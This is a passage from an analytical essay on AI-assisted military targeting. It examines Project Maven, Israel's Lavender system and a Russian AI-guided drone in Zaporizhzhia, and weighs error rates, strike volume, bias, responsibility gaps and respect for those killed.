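The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both strict and loose rules. This makes it hard to separate the effect of Maven from that of the rule change. A comparison starting in March 2017, when the loose rules were already in place, would be cleaner, but it would include only nine months of strikes before Maven, and the numbers would be very small.

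An even better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months. The Pentagon's secrecy prevents this. The number of strikes the software assisted is classified, and the military itself may not always know which ones they were. Airwars asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, about a strike that killed a student in Iraq in February 2024. The command first said there was no indication that AI was involved, then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 that an official had described as AI-assisted.

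Even the number of strikes is uncertain. Several forces carry out drone strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can attribute other countries' attacks to the United States. Narrow criteria can miss American strikes, because the United States has a history of passing off its covert strikes as somebody else's.

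The data don't show that Maven killed more civilians, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The headline suggests more than the figures support. Shabibi makes a stronger case that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which makes the main Maven platform, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the reply quoted by Bot Mutiny includes no data.

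The evidence may get worse. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has cut key civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database. Anyone trying to find out whether Maven makes strikes safer would need those people and records.

### Two strikes: Barisha and Minab

One strike in which the software's role is known took place near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. According to Shabibi, who cites Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two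 of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon has never released the results of a second review. But if Barakat's account is right, the Maven software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the fatal mistake was to treat the people inside as a threat. A test of detection accuracy would have counted this as a success. Without Maven, the military might never have noticed the car.

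Much less is known about the worst recent case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Iranian authorities have given death tolls ranging from 155 to more than 175, and most of the dead were students and teachers. An initial military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible, but the Pentagon had not published a final conclusion by July, when Hudson (2026) wrote *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

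Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Hudson. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said the military used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The software therefore probably played some part in the attack on the school. It may have proposed the building as a target, displayed a target that people had already chosen, or passed on a mistake from an old list. Only the first would be a machine's error of identification, so the strike can't be counted for or against premise 2 until investigators establish which happened.

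Both strikes also concern decision-support software. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Maven, because the definition states are using in Geneva requires a single system to select and strike the target.

### Which comparison matters

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos's snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

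Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks AI might have prevented this by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He still wants a human to make the decision. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that in close combat on the ground AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do". His story is evidence for premise 1, because it shows an experienced officer with good equipment and several sources of information making a serious mistake, but it doesn't prove his claim about close combat. It also points to a third option besides the unaided soldier and the machine alone, in which a machine warns the soldier.

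The invented example of 900 civilians and 100 fighters shows how much this option could matter. Suppose the soldier and the machine make mistakes independently, so that the machine is no more likely to misjudge a civilian whom the soldier has misjudged than any other civilian.

| Who is attacked | Civilians | Fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the soldier flags | 90 | 80 |
| Everyone the machine flags | 45 | 90 |
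| Only people whom both flag | about 5 | 72 |
| Anyone whom either flags | about 130 | 98 |

Pairing a soldier with a machine produces the best or the worst result for civilians, depending on what the machine is allowed to do. A machine that can only object, as Ramos imagines, removes mistakes, but if it can also add targets that the soldier then accepts, it adds its own mistakes to the soldier's, which is roughly what seems to have happened at Barisha.

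Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Ramos's three sources agreed and were all misleading, perhaps because the snipers and gunners had reason to expect an enemy where they were looking. A machine that watched the same ridge through the same smoke might have made the same mistake. If all 45 of the machine's mistakes in the example were among the soldier's 90, requiring both to agree would still leave 45 civilians under attack, as many as with the machine alone, and the army would hit fewer fighters. A warning helps most when it draws on information that the soldier doesn't have. For Ramos, that could have been the position of the other Rangers, which an army can track with transmitters. Civilians don't carry transmitters, so protecting them is harder.

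A soldier can also ignore a correct warning, or trust the machine so much that he treats the absence of a warning as permission to attack. The table assumes that the soldier always obeys the warning, so these habits have to be measured with real soldiers under realistic time pressure.

Advocates of autonomous weapons usually compare the machine with an unaided soldier. If a warned soldier does better than either, an army would have no humanitarian reason to let the machine fire by itself, even if premise 2 is true. The case for autonomy would then apply only when nobody can answer a warning in time, such as when an enemy has jammed a drone's radio link. Even then, the army could call off the attack.

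## Why a lower error rate may not settle the matter: scale, bias and accountability

Even if premise 2 is true, and a machine makes fewer targeting mistakes than a soldier doing the same task, civilians may be no safer. An army that finds targets faster may carry out more attacks.

wrongful strikes = error rate × number of strikes

The error rate here is the share of strikes aimed at someone or something that wasn't a lawful target. As an invented example, if soldiers carry out 100 strikes and get 10% wrong, that makes 10 wrongful strikes. If machines cut the rate to 5% but the army now carries out 400 strikes, that makes 20. The machines reduce the number of wrongful strikes only if

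strikes with machines / strikes without them < soldiers' error rate / machines' error rate

The right-hand side is 2 in the example, so the army breaks even at 200 strikes.

Armies want the speed that AI targeting offers. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that Maven helped the United States generate more than 1,000 targets a day, and that American forces bombed more targets in 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State had in more than six months. A war against a state offers more targets than a war against a militia, so the software can't account for the whole difference.

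More strikes don't always mean more deaths, though. If the 10 wrongful strikes used heavy bombs and killed six civilians each, and the 20 used small drones and killed two each, the toll would fall from 60 to 40. Premise 3 could therefore still be true after a large rise in the number of strikes if precise weapons replaced heavier ones.

### Lavender

The most detailed account of targeting software at this scale is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army gave data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to a program called Lavender. The program looked for similar features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers checked several hundred of its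 selections by hand and found that about 10% did not belong to Hamas. The officers said the army then let them adopt its selections with almost no checking. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person, to confirm that the target was a man.

If 10% of the full list was wrong, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of strikes or deaths. The 10% may also be too low for the list at its longest, because the list grew when the army lowered the rating needed to mark someone as a militant, which brought in police and civil defence workers. One officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The two numbers in the formula are therefore linked, because an army that lowers the threshold to get more targets will usually raise the error rate as well.

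The officers said that in earlier wars analysts had built individual cases against a few dozen senior commanders. If those analysts had targeted 50 people and been wrong about all of them, they would have wrongly marked 50 people, compared with Lavender's 3,700. A defender of Lavender could still truthfully call its mistakes rare, because those same 3,700 people are only 0.16% of Gaza's residents.

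Even a perfect list would have left many civilians in danger. According to the officers, the army preferred to bomb the men on it at home, often with unguided bombs, and early in the war accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 such strikes each killed three bystanders and that 10 of the strikes were aimed at the wrong man. The strikes would kill 310 civilians, including the 10 misidentified men. Cancelling the 10 mistaken strikes would save 40 of them, but the other 270 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants. Fortune (2024) likewise suggested that how the army reportedly used Lavender's output may explain some of the death toll.

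The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It says that an analyst must identify each target independently, that a commander approves each strike after assessing the expected civilian harm, and that the tools reduce errors. The IDF also told the Guardian that the "clear majority" of its munitions were precision-guided. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

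A defender of the technology can reply that commanders choose how many strikes to carry out. The officers' account supports this, because they said the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target before it turned to software to find them. But the software made that policy practical, since the officers also said that analysts could not have investigated tens of thousands of people one by one.

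An army could instead keep the number of strikes fixed and spend the time the software saves on checking each target. Premise 3 holds for an army that does this. In Somalia, the number of American strikes more than doubled after Maven arrived, though looser rules probably explain much of that rise.

### One fault in every machine

Soldiers make different mistakes from one another, whereas a thousand drones with the same software may all make the same one. Suppose there are 400 strikes, 20 a day for 20 days, with an error rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, there is about one wrongful strike a day. If they all come from a fault that appears only in snow, and it snows on one day, there are 20 wrongful strikes that day and none on the others. The average is the same, but a developer who had tested the drones only in dry weather would have found no errors.

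Lavender reportedly had a fault of this kind. A source who worked with the team that trained it told +972 Magazine that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. As a result, the program treated some civilian patterns of communication as suspicious across the whole population. A human analyst with the same misconception would have affected only the cases they reviewed.

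The same property can help, because engineers can correct every machine with one update, while an army has to retrain soldiers one at a time. Soldiers can also share a fault, as when American troops in Vietnam treated black clothing as the mark of an enemy. A shared fault does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, which could be a long time in a war. An army would limit the damage by installing new software in a few machines first and investigating their strikes before updating the rest.

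### Who bears the mistakes

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose an area contains 900 townspeople and 100 herders, all civilians, and the herders carry rifles to protect their animals.

| | Soldier wrongly flags | Machine wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| 900 townspeople | 54 (6%) | 9 (1%) |
| 100 herders | 6 (6%) | 30 (30%) |
| All 1,000 civilians | 60 (6%) | 39 (3.9%) |

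The machine wrongly flags 21 fewer people overall, but it is five times as likely as the soldier to wrongly flag a herder. Premise 3 holds here, but premise 4 becomes harder to defend, because making the townspeople safer would put the herders in more danger. If half the valley's civilians were herders, premise 3 would fail, because the machine would wrongly flag 155 people out of 1,000, while the soldier would still wrongly flag only 60.

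*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains how such gaps arise. Some come from society, for example when news archives contain more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones. Others come from the proxies developers use to identify fighters who wear no uniform. One such proxy is carrying weapons in a group, which people may also do on a hunt or at a festival. Still others appear during the war, as the population changes and the training data goes out of date. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. Software might mistake a deaf person for a threat because they don't respond to a warning.

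Civilians can also suffer because software overlooks them. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, a short version of the SIPRI study, give the example of a program that estimates how many civilians are near a target but was trained on data that included few wheelchair users. The program may fail to count them, and a commander who relies on it would then underestimate the harm when judging proportionality.

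SIPRI's study drew on existing research and on hypothetical cases discussed with 15 experts, so it is useful for knowing what to test but doesn't establish how large these gaps are in real weapons. If the officers' account is right, Lavender offers some examples from the field. It confused militants with their relatives, with people who had the same name, and with people who had been given a militant's old phone. The check that the target was male could catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

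Soldiers are biased too, and Bruun and Bo call bias an old problem in armies. A machine's bias may be easier to measure, because a tester can show it thousands of labelled images of herders, count the mistakes, and repeat the test after engineers change the software. A frightened young soldier can't be tested this way. If the test reveals the 30% error rate in the table, the developer can retrain the machine, or the army can keep it out of the herders' valley.

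This works only for groups the tester thinks to include. If herders were 1% of the population, a representative sample of 1,000 people would contain about ten, too few for a reliable estimate. Bruun and Bo also point out that better data about a local population may require more surveillance of it. They would limit autonomous weapons to situations with little risk of harmful bias, such as attacks on easily recognisable military objects in places without civilians.

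### Who answers for a wrongful killing

A responsibility gap is a wrongful killing for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft has perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow argues that here there would be nobody to charge:

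1. In a just war, someone must be morally and legally responsible for the deaths, above all those of civilians.
2. The designers aren't responsible, because they built the weapon to learn and to make choices that they could not predict or control.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because the weapon chose the target. A commander does not answer for a subordinate's disobedience merely because they gave the orders.
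4. The machine isn't responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow gives two reasons for the opening premise. The first is that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why. The second is that without identifiable culprits, there could be no prosecutions to deter war crimes. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to a weapon that would make such deaths normal.

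The step about the commander is the easiest to attack. Sparrow, quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017), allows that an army could insist on holding the officer responsible, but objects that the officer would then sometimes answer for actions "over which they had no control". But the officer does control whether to launch the weapon. An officer who launches it knowing that 5% of its strikes will be wrong has accepted that some strikes will be wrong, even without being able to predict which ones.

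Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child may be too young to be fully responsible for a killing, but that doesn't excuse the warlord who armed the child. Likewise, the people who deploy a machine that isn't competent to fight, usually including senior officers and politicians, are responsible for what it does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also assigns responsibility through the military chain of command, which already divides it among many people.

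Makers can be at fault too, for example if they hide poor test results. A state can also owe compensation for unlawful acts by its forces even when no individual has committed a crime. Holding the state responsible would give relatives an answer and perhaps some money, but it might not lead to a trial. A criminal court would usually need proof of what an individual knew or intended, which is hard to find when a dozen people each made a small decision.

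To decide how reliable the machines must be, Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. This is the reliability a system must have once society has weighed its value against the harm from failure and considered who bears that harm. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money. Regulators have to judge a drug across the whole population of patients, so if they accept hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single case doesn't show that the drug is defective. The company is still responsible for the harm, but not to blame for it.

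Simpson and Müller deny that there is a responsibility gap but accept that there is a "blameworthiness" gap. They consider this gap acceptable if the weapons distribute risk fairly, and they want governments to regulate design and manufacture to ensure that they do.

People crossing a bridge benefit from it, and their own government inspects it, but civilians in a war zone may gain nothing from the weapon, and the government that sets the tolerance level may be the one attacking them. Simpson and Müller recognise that a risk can fall on people who neither benefit nor consent, but a written rule won't make an army weigh enemy civilians' lives fairly. According to the officers, the Israeli army set its own tolerance level when it accepted Lavender's 10% error rate. One of them said, "Mistakes were treated statistically." No outside regulator had approved the figure. In most wars there is also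 no reliable count of wrongful strikes, whereas drug regulators can count side effects.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation on which most accounts depend. Moffett writes that the Russians had trained the drones to attack fuel canisters and that the operators could not control them in flight.

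Some coverage treated the drone as wholly independent. Ruberry's article (2026) is titled *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone as guided entirely by AI. Sparrow, interviewed in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), was less sure, saying that people had decided the drone would attack gas cylinders and had chosen the service station to send it towards, which left "not an enormous amount of choice". If the drone found the cylinders by itself and attacked without further human action, it still fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which doesn't require it to have much choice.

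Sparrow's responsibility gap doesn't appear in this case, because people chose the type of target, wrote the software and launched the drone towards a city. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found the object-recognition code in the wreckage, unencrypted and readable, so they may be able to establish what the developers told the drone to look for. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. The obstacle to a trial is that the suspects are presumably in Russia, as they would be if a pilot had steered the drone.

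The deaths may not have resulted from a targeting error. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target. It might have recognised the cylinders correctly and still killed three people, and it might have killed more if it had reached them.

A tolerance level for such drones would have to cover crashes as well as recognition errors. Under Simpson and Müller's approach, whoever sent an experimental weapon into a city without adequate testing would be at fault, like the builder who put too much sand in the concrete. But the approach needs a regulator, and Russia would have to regulate its own army in the middle of a war. Controls on parts would not easily replace regulation, because the drone ran on a small Nvidia computer that Ruberry says is not sold in Russia but is available from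 resellers.

### Respect for the people killed

Greater accuracy and better records could answer much of the criticism about scale, bias and accountability, but Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) offers an objection that would remain even if a machine never misidentified anyone. Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's argument that people must treat their enemies as fellow human beings even while trying to kill them. A soldier who asks whether the man in a doorway is a civilian acknowledges that the man may have a right not to be attacked. If a machine selects him, nobody seems to have considered him at all, which would wrong an enemy fighter as much as a civilian.

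Sparrow then finds a problem with this argument. A robot that isn't a moral agent is only a tool, so the relationship that matters is between the victim and the officer who launched it. The officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates, and most people accept the use of cruise missiles.

So Sparrow relies on convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead don't suffer, and what counts as contempt depends partly on what people generally believe. Sparrow argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone is deeply disrespectful, and a survey found strong public hostility to the idea. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons, though it leaves the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". Public feeling may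 change as the weapons become familiar, and people might answer the survey differently if they were told that the robot would kill fewer civilians.

The objection also applies where the case for machines is strongest. Sparrow grants that machines might identify targets more reliably than people in submarine warfare, in air combat or against tanks, where there are few civilians and the targets look distinctive. The main difficulty there would be recognising a crew that has surrendered or can no longer fight. But submarines and tanks have people inside, and if it is disrespectful to let a machine select someone to kill, it should also be disrespectful to let it select their tank. Yet in the 2026 interview, Sparrow said it is "hard to get too worried about" modern anti-tank mines, which can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle. Perhaps what disturbs people is a machine that selects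 human beings as such, and the ICRC wants a treaty to draw a similar line.

It is harder to say how much respect should count if the machine would save civilian lives. Sparrow argues that matching or beating the human baseline may be the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters isn't excused because other soldiers kill three. That argument is fair when applied to the soldier, who could have taken more care, but less convincing for an army that can only choose between a method that kills two and one that kills three.

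Some advocates appeal to what civilians would want. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two threats to their lives haven't freely consented to either. Their preference can't justify an attack, but it is a strong reason to use the method they fear less if the attack will happen anyway.
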